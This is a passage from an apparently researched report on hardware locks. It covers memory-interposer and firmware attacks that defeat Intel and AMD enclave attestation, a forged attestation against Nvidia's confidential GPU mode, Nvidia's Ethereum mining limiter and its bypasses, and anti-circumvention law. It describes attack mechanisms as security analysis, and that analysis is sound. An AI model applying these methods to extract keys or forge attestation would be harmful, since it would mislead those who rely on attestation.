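The other missing protection is freshness, the assurance that memory holds the latest data. In the toy version, address 2 holds a 5, stored as 79. The program writes a 9, which should replace the 79 with 83. If someone blocks that write, the 79 stays, and the processor later decrypts it to a valid but outdated 5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, whose owner cannot tell that the last line is missing.

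### Four attacks with an interposer

Each of these attacks required the attacker to fit an interposer and control the server's system software. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products affected | Result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Read and changed SGX memory, falsified AMD attestation | Out of scope |
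| WireTap, 2025 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Forged Intel attestation | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Extracted Intel attestation keys and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope, and AMD planned no fix |
| DDRop, September 2026 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Forged TDX attestation, read protected memory | Intel and AMD had advance notice |

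WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, only observed memory traffic (Underhill, 2025, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*). Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interfered with it. The interposer made two addresses point to the same place in memory, but only after the server had booted and finished checking for such duplicates (Keysight, 2025). The attacker could then use one address to read or replace what the processor had stored at the other.

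TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5. Earlier research had estimated that equipment for watching memory traffic cost around $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves often reassured users that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues watched DDR5 traffic for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment and hobbyist soldering skills. AMD launched one of the Zen 5 server processors in October 2024, according to XCA, a site about attacks on AMD's enclaves, so that generation had been on sale for about a year when TEE.fail appeared.

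On Intel's processors, SGX and TDX both depend on one Intel program, whose key is used to certify the keys that sign attestations. The team extracted this key from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any statement, including statements about enclaves that did not exist.

They also tested live services. BuilderNet helps assemble blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars in value each month. A dishonest operator could read its secret settings and trade ahead of its users undetected. The team also extracted the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain whose master key had already been exposed through an unpatched PC three years earlier. This time they took a key directly from the network's own enclave, so better protection for Intel's attestation programs would not have helped.

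AMD had added a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory, but it did not stop an attacker with physical access from reading that encrypted data off the memory bus.

Intel's usual remedy is new microcode followed by new keys, but Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change the memory encryption circuits in current processors. If Intel issued a new key to an affected machine, the owner could extract that one too.

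DDRop made the attack harder to notice. The TEE.fail equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, while DDRop's small board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The board makes the memory module discard chosen writes and keeps the processor from detecting this. The attacker needs physical access only once, to install the board, and does everything else in software.

When Intel's trusted firmware creates a new table of the memory that a virtual machine may use, it first fills the table with blanks. If DDRop drops those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker left there beforehand, and the attacker's virtual machine can reach any memory in the server. The team used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which worked in about half of attempts. They then copied its memory and restored the original state. TDX has an optional stronger mode that prevents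 this.

The stronger mode did not prevent forged attestation. It blocks tampering with memory protected by someone else's key, but the attacker altered the records of a virtual machine they had started themselves, under its own key. They replaced the measurement of its software with that of a trusted program, and the processor then signed a false report with its genuine key. Intel has no leaked key to revoke, so a verifier would need another way to detect the false report.

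The team has published its board designs and attack code, so DDRop is closer to a ready-made attack than the other three, although someone still has to assemble the board.

### How Nvidia's attestation failed without a break of the GPU

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, also have a confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU works with a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor, and the two encrypt the data that passes between them. The GPU uses its own key to sign a statement that it is genuine and in confidential mode. The processor signs a separate statement about the software in the virtual machine.

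A customer needs both the processor's attestation and the GPU's. The GPU's attestation does not show who is using the GPU, so the customer relies on software in the virtual machine to check the GPU and send data only to that GPU. The customer can tell that the right software is running only from the processor's attestation.

Chuang and colleagues used their extracted Intel key to forge the processor's attestation. Instead of using a protected GPU of their own, they presented a valid attestation from a GPU in a different computer. In this way they ran a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, and both passed Nvidia's attestation without any protection. The team never extracted a key from a GPU. The GPU attestation was genuine, but it came from a GPU that was not doing the customer's work. A rule for AI chips that depended on the host processor to report what the chips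 were doing would have the same weakness.

### Attacks that AMD had promised to stop

In November 2026, researchers published two attacks on SEV-SNP that do not require an interposer (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

The Mior attack, from ETH Zurich, requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the server's start-up software, plus a device such as a graphics card. When an AMD server starts, a small security processor fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory. The team redirected these writes to the memory of a graphics card it controlled. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the security processor's checks still passed, but the real protections were never initialised. The hypervisor could then rewrite the table, turn on debugging for a protected virtual machine, and read or change its memory. This worked in all 1,000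 attempts. In another test, the team gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so AMD's signed reports described the wrong software.

Skyfall, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google, requires control of only the hypervisor, but it cannot change a virtual machine's memory or forge an attestation report. *SKYFALL* traces the vulnerability to the way AMD's processors predict where data is in the cache. If the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of that machine's saved state stays in the cache, where the hypervisor can read it. The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way, though they had altered the test machine to pause at the right moment.

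The Mior team says its attack stays within AMD's threat model, which explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted. AMD treated both attacks as flaws to fix. It lists a firmware fix for Mior and a microcode fix for Skyfall, both dated 12 August, three months before publication. But it did not plan to give server makers the full platform update for Skyfall until November, or the one for Mior until December.

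Some of the same researchers had already corrupted the ownership table in two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior. XCA also describes Staleus, another software-only attack, which succeeded every time on two generations of AMD processors. An operator could therefore have cheated at several points without opening a server.

Flaws like these can at least be repaired. AMD's bulletin on Fabricked, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, lists updates from November and December 2025 for four processor families, along with the version numbers that an updated machine reports when it attests. A remote party can therefore refuse a machine that lacks the update, as with Intel's microcode.

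### Who controls the building

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attack did not change Intel's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says such attacks are out of scope, and that AMD therefore plans no fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for planning no fix for attacks that make two addresses share one location in memory.

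The vendors have a reasonable case for leaving physical attacks out of the threat model. Enclaves greatly reduce the number of people who can read a customer's data, though not to zero. A hacker who takes over a cloud company's software from abroad cannot also insert a circuit board, and a large cloud company has guards and cameras. Asad and colleagues argue that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the vendors' decision.

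However, AMD has sometimes fixed flaws outside this boundary. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. AMD considered it out of scope but released fixes in December 2025. It had also added a start-up check against an earlier memory attack. Whether AMD fixes a flaw seems to depend partly on whether it can do so in firmware.

Many buyers relied on enclaves for more protection than the vendors had offered. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticizes exaggerated promises from large and small companies that use enclaves. Blockchain services were the clearest case. Many let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is, because the services are meant to avoid trusting the operator. Such a machine may be in a stranger's home, without the physical security that the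 vendors' argument assumes.

Even in a guarded building, someone may get a few minutes with a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get physical access. A report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The risk to a bank that rents a cloud server is real but probably modest, because the insider also has to control the server's software and find the machine that runs the bank's work.

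The vendors' argument fails completely when the restriction is aimed at the operator, because the operator employs the guards, decides who enters, and can take as long as it likes with each machine. Tight physical security would then help the operator cheat by keeping inspectors out. Cost would hardly matter either. Even if every server needed its own DDRop board, the parts for a thousand servers would come to about $159,000.

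### Tying a machine to a known organisation

The most direct remedy would be for new processors to restore freshness checks and encryption that changes with each write, but Chuang and colleagues say that protecting a terabyte of memory this way needs more research. Intel has dropped the PC enclaves that had both features, partly because they reduced performance. Current servers will remain vulnerable as long as people use them.

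Services have instead begun to check where a machine is, but ordinary attestation is poor evidence of location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on a flaw found by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could silently redirect a customer's connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one, so that the customer checked the first machine but encrypted data for the second. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. The flaw affected the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

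*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes having an organisation vouch for its own machines. Each server processor has a unique identity number that appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificates. The organisation signs a certificate for each number, and the customer checks that the number in the certificate matches the one in the attestation. An attacker who extracts a key from a processor at home cannot pass this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a processor the organisation has not certified. In Sakurai's tests, the check took about five milliseconds. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

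Similar schemes already exist. AMD's is mainly for cloud companies, which can register to get their own signing keys, and it works only with SEV-SNP. Intel's lets any owner vouch for a machine, but it works only with Intel's enclaves. A third proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, uses the server's TPM, which takes several hundred milliseconds per check and adds its own weaknesses to the enclave's.

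All of these help a customer who trusts the organisation but worries about impostors. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, whether through poor management or supply-chain tampering. A server with a DDRop board in it would still report its real identity number, so its certificate would match.

If the organisation is the attacker, it would be signing certificates for machines it had tampered with. An outside inspector could issue the certificates instead, but would have to examine and seal each server first, then return often enough to notice a broken seal.

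## Slowing chosen workloads: graphics-card locks and the mining limiter

A device with a selective limit runs whatever its holder chooses, but slows down when it detects one particular use. This differs from a console, which blocks unapproved software, and from a server with an enclave, which reports what it is running. From February 2021, Nvidia sold graphics cards that ran games at full speed but mined Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, at about half speed. Proposals to throttle AI training depend on the same kind of detection.

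A selective limit can miss the forbidden use or slow a customer who is doing something else. A maker who tightens the test for mining to catch more miners risks slowing more games.

Chip makers also limit products by permanently disabling some of a chip's circuits at the factory, often by burning fuses. Those circuits are then off for every program, so the chip doesn't need to detect which kind is running. But Ethereum mining used the same memory and arithmetic circuits as games, so Nvidia could not have blocked mining this way without ruining the cards for gamers. It needed a test that detected mining while the card was running, and miners could experiment with that test until they found a way round it.

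### Charging more for the same chip

Long before the mining limiter, Nvidia used restrictions to sell similar hardware at different prices. It sold GeForce cards to gamers and Quadro cards to engineers and designers. Tech ARP's *NVIDIA GeForce To Quadro Soft-Mod Guide* put the price of a Quadro at two to five times that of its GeForce counterpart, although the hardware was virtually identical. According to Hardware Secrets, Russian and Chinese programmers discovered that several GeForce chips were Quadro chips with the professional features turned off.

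Nvidia enforced the difference in its driver, the program through which a PC controls the card. According to Guru3D, the driver read an identification number from the card and enabled features based on it. Owners could therefore unlock features by changing either the number or the driver. At first they had to solder parts on the circuit board, according to Warp2Search. This was delicate work that could ruin an expensive card, but the programmer Alexey Nikolajchuk then wrote SoftQuadro, a free download that patched the driver instead.

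By 2013 hobbyists were soldering again, and one turned half of a GTX 690, a gaming card with two chips, into a Quadro K5000 by changing the resistors that set its identification number. The K5000 cost about twice as much, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tweaker Turns GeForce GTX 690 Into a Quadro K5000*. The hobbyist wanted a multi-monitor feature that GeForce cards supported on Windows but not on Linux. As with the consoles, the restriction gave a skilled Linux user a reason to attack it.

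A new identification number could only turn on what the chip already contained. The GTX 690 did double-precision arithmetic, which scientific programs use for extra accuracy, at 1/24 of its single-precision speed. No resistor or patch could raise that ratio, because the card had no more double-precision circuits to switch on, as a contributor explained in *Double precision performance GTX690 & Tesla K20*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. Nvidia's Titan, another gaming card, did have more of these circuits. Its owners could get the full speed, a third of the single-precision rate, by choosing an option in the driver's control panel, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce GTX Titan 6 GB* describes.

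### Virtualisation moves into the chip

In 2021 hobbyists unlocked another feature that Nvidia reserved for expensive cards. Nvidia's vGPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one graphics card, supported only certain professional and data-centre models. A free tool gave the software a supported model's identification number in place of the card's own, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack*. This time nobody had to solder anything. The project's description, in hxlls's copy of *vgpu_unlock*, calls the restriction "only a software limitation" on consumer cards that share a chip with a supported one.

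The tool worked on most cards up to the RTX 20 series but failed on the RTX 30 series. Shah (2021) explained in *vGPU_Unlock Wiki* that the newer professional cards relied on a hardware feature for sharing, which Nvidia had probably disabled in the firmware of consumer models. When the project's members tried an RTX 3090, the virtual machine crashed as soon as its driver loaded. A contributor to the forum thread *SR-IOV on NVIDIA 40x0 or 50x0?* recalled that Nvidia had physically fused the feature off. It's unclear which account is right, but *NVIDIA vGPU on Proxmox*, a later guide for hobbyists, still warned that RTX 30 and 40 cards would not work.

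Nvidia was protecting the same feature against much the same people, so the outcome probably changed because of where it enforced the limit. When software on the owner's PC enforced it, the owner could alter that software or feed it false information. Firmware on the card is harder to alter. According to TechPowerUp, Nvidia's graphics chips since the GeForce 900 series have included a security processor that stops a card from starting with unauthorised firmware. Hobbyists eventually wrote tools that got past the signature check, but only on cards up to the RTX 20 series. The mining limiter arrived with the RTX 30 series, so these tools could not defeat its firmware protection.

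### Recognising Ethereum mining

Ethereum paid people, known as miners, to run hash calculations on their computers, and a miner's income was roughly proportional to the number of hashes their graphics cards could compute each second. When the price of Ethereum rose sharply during a worldwide chip shortage, miners bought graphics cards in bulk and gamers struggled to find any.

Each Ethereum hash required reading about 8 kilobytes from unpredictable places in a table of several gigabytes, so the speed of a card's memory set its hash rate. An RTX 3060 can read 360 gigabytes a second, which allows at most about 44 million hashes a second. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* measured just under 42 million with the limiter off and the card at its normal settings.

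A card that was mining therefore spent nearly all its time on random memory reads. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (Smith, 2021) calls this pattern easy to tell apart from games and even from other kinds of computing. Smith had not seen the limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060. The driver also checked for indirect signs of mining, such as the width of the connection between the card and the PC. Miners often attach many cards to one computer through narrow connections, while a gaming PC normally uses a wide one.

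The test was accurate partly because it was narrow. It slowed the mining of Ethereum and Ethereum Classic, which used almost the same algorithm, but the cards could still mine various other coins at full speed. This mattered little as long as Ethereum was by far the most profitable coin to mine on graphics cards.

Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) said that the driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia intended miners to buy a new line of cards without video outputs instead. These were a poor substitute, since the fastest managed 86 million hashes a second at 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 without the limiter managed 98 million at 224 watts (AnandTech, *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated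 Mining Hardware*).

TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quoted Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo's reply to a journalist who doubted that the company was telling the whole story. Del Rizzo wrote that the limit was not only in the driver and that there was a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. The parts checked one another's signatures, so a SoftQuadro-style patched driver would not work.

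### Three versions in eleven months

Nvidia itself disabled the limiter in some configurations less than three weeks after the launch, when it released driver 470.05 in March to developers and people testing new versions of Windows. The driver contained code meant for internal use that turned the limiter off. Legit Reviews installed the driver, changed nothing else, and saw the hash rate rise from just under 22 million to just under 42 million hashes per second.

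The handshake did not block the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the driver also had no expiry date and that too many people had copies for Nvidia to withdraw it. The damage was somewhat limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because the check on the width of the connection still worked. Some miners got around the remaining checks with dummy plugs that imitate a monitor.

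Nvidia could correct the mistake only in new cards. A revised RTX 3060 went on sale in mid-May, with firmware that blocked older drivers. Later that month Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR). Those three models had already been on sale without a limiter for five to eight months. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling said that cards people had already bought would not change.

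| Version | First sold | Workarounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | RTX 3060, February 2021 | About full speed with Nvidia's own driver, March 2021 |
| Second | Revised RTX 3060 and LHR models of the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080, May 2021 | About 70 per cent in August 2021, full speed in May 2022 |
| Third | RTX 3080 with 12 gigabytes and RTX 3050, January 2022 | 90 per cent in May 2022 |

The second version worked fully for less than three months. On 15 August 2021 a new release of NBMiner, a popular mining program, raised LHR cards from 50 per cent of full speed to between 68 and 70 per cent, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). It ran on Linux as well as Windows, so large mines could use it. Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30 per cent to mine a second coin at the same time.

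Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance* notes that NBMiner worked with Nvidia's latest drivers, so miners apparently did not have to break the handshake or replace anything Nvidia had signed. The handshake protected the limiter from removal, but the limiter still had to recognise mining from the behaviour of a program that the miner had written and could change at will. The program's developers could try variations on their own cards and see at once which ran faster.

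Other people avoided the limiter by using hardware without it. Nvidia did not limit the RTX 3090, because its $1,500 price already made it less attractive to miners. Nvidia did not limit laptop chips either, and in March 2022 desktop cards built around them appeared on Goofish, a Chinese used-goods marketplace, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia mining limiter bypassed on GPUs using a utility*.

### The theft from Nvidia

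In late February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ said it had stolen more than a terabyte of data from Nvidia, including source code for drivers and firmware. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022) reports that the group, which did not ask for money at first, threatened to release files about Nvidia's hardware unless the company removed the mining limiter from the RTX 30 series. On 1 March it also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source.

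TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware, and Hash Rate* (2022) reported that the group also claimed to be selling a bypass for the second version of the limiter, but PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* found no confirmation that it worked. Nvidia said it expected no disruption to its business, and it kept the limiter.

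The full unlock came about ten weeks after the theft. The company that produced it did not explain its method, so outsiders could not tell whether the stolen files had helped. Either way, a limiter that depends on hiding how it recognises a workload is vulnerable to a breach of the maker's network.

### What full speed was worth in May 2022

On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, which supplies mining software and services, announced that it had fully unlocked LHR cards. At first its QuickMiner program ran only on Windows and did not work on the two models with the third version of the limiter. HotHardware's *NiceHash Unlocks 100% Of NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 30 LHR Mining Limiter* suggests that NiceHash kept its method secret so that Nvidia could not block it. NiceHash had a commercial reason to unlock the cards, and it claimed in the announcement, as reported by The Cryptonomist, that LHR owners would earn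 more with QuickMiner than with any similar program.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked for the RTX 3080* cites a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 million hashes a second, compared with 85 to 88 million before. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* found a similar increase, from 77 million to about 109 million, with less aggressive settings.

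Tom's Hardware put the card's earnings at around $3.50 a day, or about 3.2 cents for each million hashes a second. At that rate, the extra 30 million hashes a second were worth about 95 cents a day. Ethereum's developers were already preparing to end mining, and did so 131 days after NiceHash's announcement. Even if earnings had stayed at their May level, the unlock would have brought in only about $125 by then, on a card with a list price of $1,199.

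The same speed would have earned much more fourteen months earlier. Legit Reviews calculated in March 2021 that an RTX 3060 running at 50 million hashes a second made $5.35 a day after electricity, or 10.7 cents for each million hashes a second. At that rate, an extra 30 million would have earned about $3.20 a day, or nearly $1,200 over a year.

The full unlock also gave miners little reason to buy new cards, and mostly helped those who already owned LHR cards. Even at full speed, an RTX 3080 Ti would have taken nearly a year to pay for itself, and mining ended within a few months of the unlock.

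On 19 May NiceHash released a version of its mining software that reached 90 per cent of full speed on cards with the third version of the limiter, about four months after the first such cards went on sale. A reader commented under Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* that NBMiner had reached the same speed more than a week earlier.

### Did the limiter fail?

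Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. About a month later, Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the new driver on Ethereum Classic, and an RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 million hashes a second to more than 103 million, though mining still lost money at that speed.

The first version failed as a restriction, but the second worked better than its reputation suggests. A card bought in late May 2021 mined at 50 per cent of full speed for about 80 days and at roughly 70 per cent for the next 265, if its owner installed NBMiner as soon as the workaround came out. The limiter reduced that card's output by about a third over almost a year, when mining was often very profitable. Owners who mined a second coin at the same time lost less.

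This delay helped Nvidia, which needed the limiter to last only as long as the mining boom. NBMiner and NiceHash released their workarounds as downloads, which spread easily because they took almost no expense or work per card, whereas the GTX 690 had to be soldered. But the full unlock came too late in the boom to matter much.

The evidence that the limiter helped gamers is weak. Mining stayed profitable even at half the hash rate. Legit Reviews calculated that an RTX 3060 would have paid back its $329 list price in 62 days at full speed. At half the speed, with the same electricity bill, it would have taken about 130 days, which was still an excellent return. AleksandarK, in *NVIDIA to Introduce a New GeForce RTX 3060 GPU SKU*, reported that many people were making money from the card with the limiter on. A stronger limit might have deterred them, but it would also have done more harm to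 any customer it slowed by mistake.

The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* noted in May 2021 that Ethereum's total hash rate was still growing. This shows little about the limiter, because only the RTX 3060 had one by then. TechPowerUp later concluded that the limiter had not improved supply, and that only the crash in cryptocurrency prices and the end of Ethereum mining had stopped the demand. The timing supports this, because some cards were already selling at or below list price by May 2022, and Tom's Hardware did not expect the full unlock to change that.

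None of this shows what would have happened without the limiter, because the chip shortage, the price of Ethereum and the number of cards Nvidia could make were all changing at once. Resale prices would be a better test, since the LHR and older versions of an RTX 3080 performed equally well in games. If buyers paid much more for the older version, the limiter was making the LHR version less attractive to miners, and some of the LHR cards probably went to gamers.

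Nvidia had another reason to keep GeForce cards away from miners. Smith mentioned that after the previous mining boom, in 2018, a glut of used cards competed with new ones. The limiter does not seem to have prevented another glut, since TechPowerUp described miners flooding the market with used cards in 2022.

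## Anti-circumvention law, tested on tractors, printers and spare parts

NiceHash could advertise its unlock for Nvidia's mining limiter under its own name. An American company that advertised a DVD copier the same way could expect a lawsuit, because the United States, like many other countries, has an anti-circumvention law. Such a law forbids defeating a technical lock, whatever the purpose. It is separate from ordinary copyright law, so someone who decrypts a film to quote a few seconds in a review may break it without infringing any copyright.

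These laws protect locks on copyrighted works, which include films and the software in a tractor but not the speed at which a graphics card mines Ethereum. Manufacturers of printers and garage doors therefore tried to use the copyright in a small program to keep rivals from selling compatible parts.

### What the law forbids

In December 1996, governments meeting in Geneva adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty, which takes its name from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. It obliges members to provide "adequate legal protection" against people who circumvent the technical measures that authors use. Congress responded with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* gives the text of the relevant part, section 1201. It contains three prohibitions, one on bypassing certain locks and two on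 supplying tools:

| Type of lock | Bypassing it | Making or supplying tools to bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control, which stops people using a work without permission | Illegal, apart from exemptions | Illegal, and the three-yearly exemptions do not help |
| Copy control, which stops people copying a work | Legal in itself, though the copying may infringe copyright | Illegal |

Many locks are of both types. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* gives the example of DVD encryption, which prevents both watching and copying. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention.

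Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides which users are harmed by the ban on bypassing access controls, and exempts them for the next three years. The exemptions do not cover tools, so a farmer may have the right to bypass a lock on a tractor, but anyone who sells the farmer a program to do it risks a lawsuit. Permanent exceptions cover encryption research, security testing with the owner's permission, and reverse engineering to make one program work with another. The reverse engineering exception does allow people to share tools, but only to make programs work together.

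The European Union's 2001 copyright directive bans both circumvention and the trade in tools for it. A separate, narrower rule for computer programs covers tools whose only intended purpose is circumvention. In 2014, in Nintendo's case against the Italian retailer PC Box, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that legal protection for a console's locks must be proportionate and that national courts should look at what people actually use a device for.

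The Copyright Alliance's *Section 1201*, which puts the case for rights holders, argues that Congress wanted to encourage new ways of distributing works and to prevent piracy. A studio may well be more willing to release films digitally if it can sue sellers of copying tools. This is hard to test, though, because DVD sales grew quickly after the encryption failed.

### What the lawsuits stopped

The DVD cases show that it was much easier to stop a company than a piece of code. In August 2000 the federal court in Manhattan ordered Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, to stop posting DeCSS and knowingly linking to sites that offered it. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001. By then the program was on many websites, and opponents of the ruling had reproduced it in a haiku and on a T-shirt. In California, the body that licensed the encryption sued under trade-secret law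 instead. An appeals court threw out its injunction in 2004 because so many people had the code that it was probably no longer a secret. Norwegian courts acquitted Jon Johansen twice in 2003.

321 Studios, a Missouri company, sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops. A federal court banned the product in February 2004, and the company closed that August. Its customers could still download free programs that copied DVDs.

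Sony sued George Hotz nine days after he published the PlayStation 3's root key in January 2011. In a settlement that spring, he admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent ban on attacking Sony's products, with a penalty of $10,000 for each breach, up to $250,000. The settlement removed one very capable attacker, but the key was already public, and the suit prompted the activist collective Anonymous to attack Sony's websites.

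Nintendo and American prosecutors went further against Team Xecuter, a group that sold modchips and other devices for running copied games on the Switch. Gary Bowser, a Canadian who handled its websites and publicity, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 40 months in prison in February 2022. He agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and $10 million in a civil one, in total roughly 45 times the $320,000 or so that prosecutors said he had earned in seven years. Such penalties would deter most people from taking a similar job, but they had less effect on the supply of modchips, because other makers copied Team Xecuter's designs and by 2023 hobbyists had published a free equivalent for a circuit board costing a few dollars.

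In February 2024 Nintendo sued the company behind Yuzu, a program that ran Switch games on PCs. Users had to supply their own keys to decrypt the games, but Nintendo argued that Yuzu was still a circumvention tool because it used those keys without Nintendo's permission. The developers settled within about a week for $2.4 million and closed the project, so no court ruled on the argument. But Yuzu's code was public, and other people continued the project under new names. Nintendo later had the hosting site GitHub remove more than 8,500 copies.

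The law therefore made it harder to sell workarounds much more than it limited what people knew. A company that sells them openly can lose its bank account, suppliers and perhaps investors in a lawsuit, while an anonymous hobbyist who posts a file needs none of these. The loss of a business can still slow attackers down, since someone has to pay for long, difficult work, and a free successor may have fewer full-time developers. Nobody has good figures for how many attacks never happened because potential funders feared being sued.

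Jurisdiction also limits the law's effect on business. SlySoft sold its Blu-ray copier from Antigua, where a court fined the owner $30,000. The company closed in 2016, but within weeks some of its developers were selling the program again under another name. When Bowser was sentenced, prosecutors had not managed to bring his two co-defendants, one French and one Chinese, before an American court.

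The law also discouraged research that manufacturers might have learned from. In 2001 a Princeton team withdrew a paper on music watermarks after the recording industry sent a threatening letter, and presented it only after going to court. That July the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had come to a conference in Las Vegas to talk about weaknesses in e-book encryption. In 2002 a jury acquitted his employer, Elcomsoft, which later built iPhone exploits into forensic software. A publisher dropped Huang's book about the Xbox for fear of the DMCA, though he found another way to publish it. Cases like these probably deterred some honest researchers from looking for flaws, while pirates kept looking for them.

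### How a machine rejects a spare part

Sony, Nintendo and the film studios could say that the people they sued were helping others avoid paying. That argument doesn't apply to a farmer who fits a new sensor to a tractor, because the farmer has paid for both.

A modern tractor contains many small computers that control its engine, transmission and hydraulics. When a mechanic installs a new electronic part, it may not work, even if it is genuine, undamaged and correctly fitted, until someone uses the manufacturer's service program to load its settings and pair it with the machine. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Deere makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its equipment, and used to supply it only to authorised dealers. The same software clears fault codes and restarts a machine that has gone into "limp mode" after an emissions fault.

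Printers check their cartridges for a different reason. Many manufacturers sell printers cheaply and make their profit on ink or toner, as console makers do with games. A chip on the cartridge holds the same secret as the printer. The printer sends the chip a number, the chip combines it with the secret and returns the result, and the printer refuses to print if the result doesn't match its own calculation. The toner works without the chip. During a chip shortage in January 2022, Canon shipped some cartridges without chips and told customers how to dismiss the resulting warnings.

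Phone makers pair parts with individual devices. An iPhone records the serial numbers of parts such as its screen and battery. If a repairer fits a screen from another iPhone, the phone may show a warning or switch off features such as automatic colour adjustment, even though Apple made both screens. Someone with Apple's software has to approve the new screen's serial number.

Pairing has legitimate uses. A fingerprint reader sends data to the Secure Enclave, so a malicious replacement could help a thief unlock the phone, and stolen phones are worth less if their parts won't work in other phones. But Apple's response was sometimes out of proportion to the risk. In 2016 a software update disabled some iPhones with replacement fingerprint readers. Apple apologised and released a fix that disabled only the reader, which was enough to stop a suspect part from sending data to the Secure Enclave.

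### How owners got round the locks

In 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that American farmers were buying cracked copies of Deere's service program and related files, many from Ukraine and elsewhere in Eastern Europe. The copies gave farmers the tool that dealers already had, and the tractor accepted it, so farmers did not need to attack the tractor itself. Every dealer's laptop held a copy, so Deere had little hope of keeping the program secret.

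The researcher known as Sick Codes demonstrated a deeper attack at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2022. He took full control of the computer behind a Deere touchscreen and ran a farm-themed version of the game *Doom* on it. The attack took him months and required opening the unit and working on its circuit board, and nobody packaged it for farmers. The cracked service program would have been far more useful to a farmer with a broken combine in harvest week.

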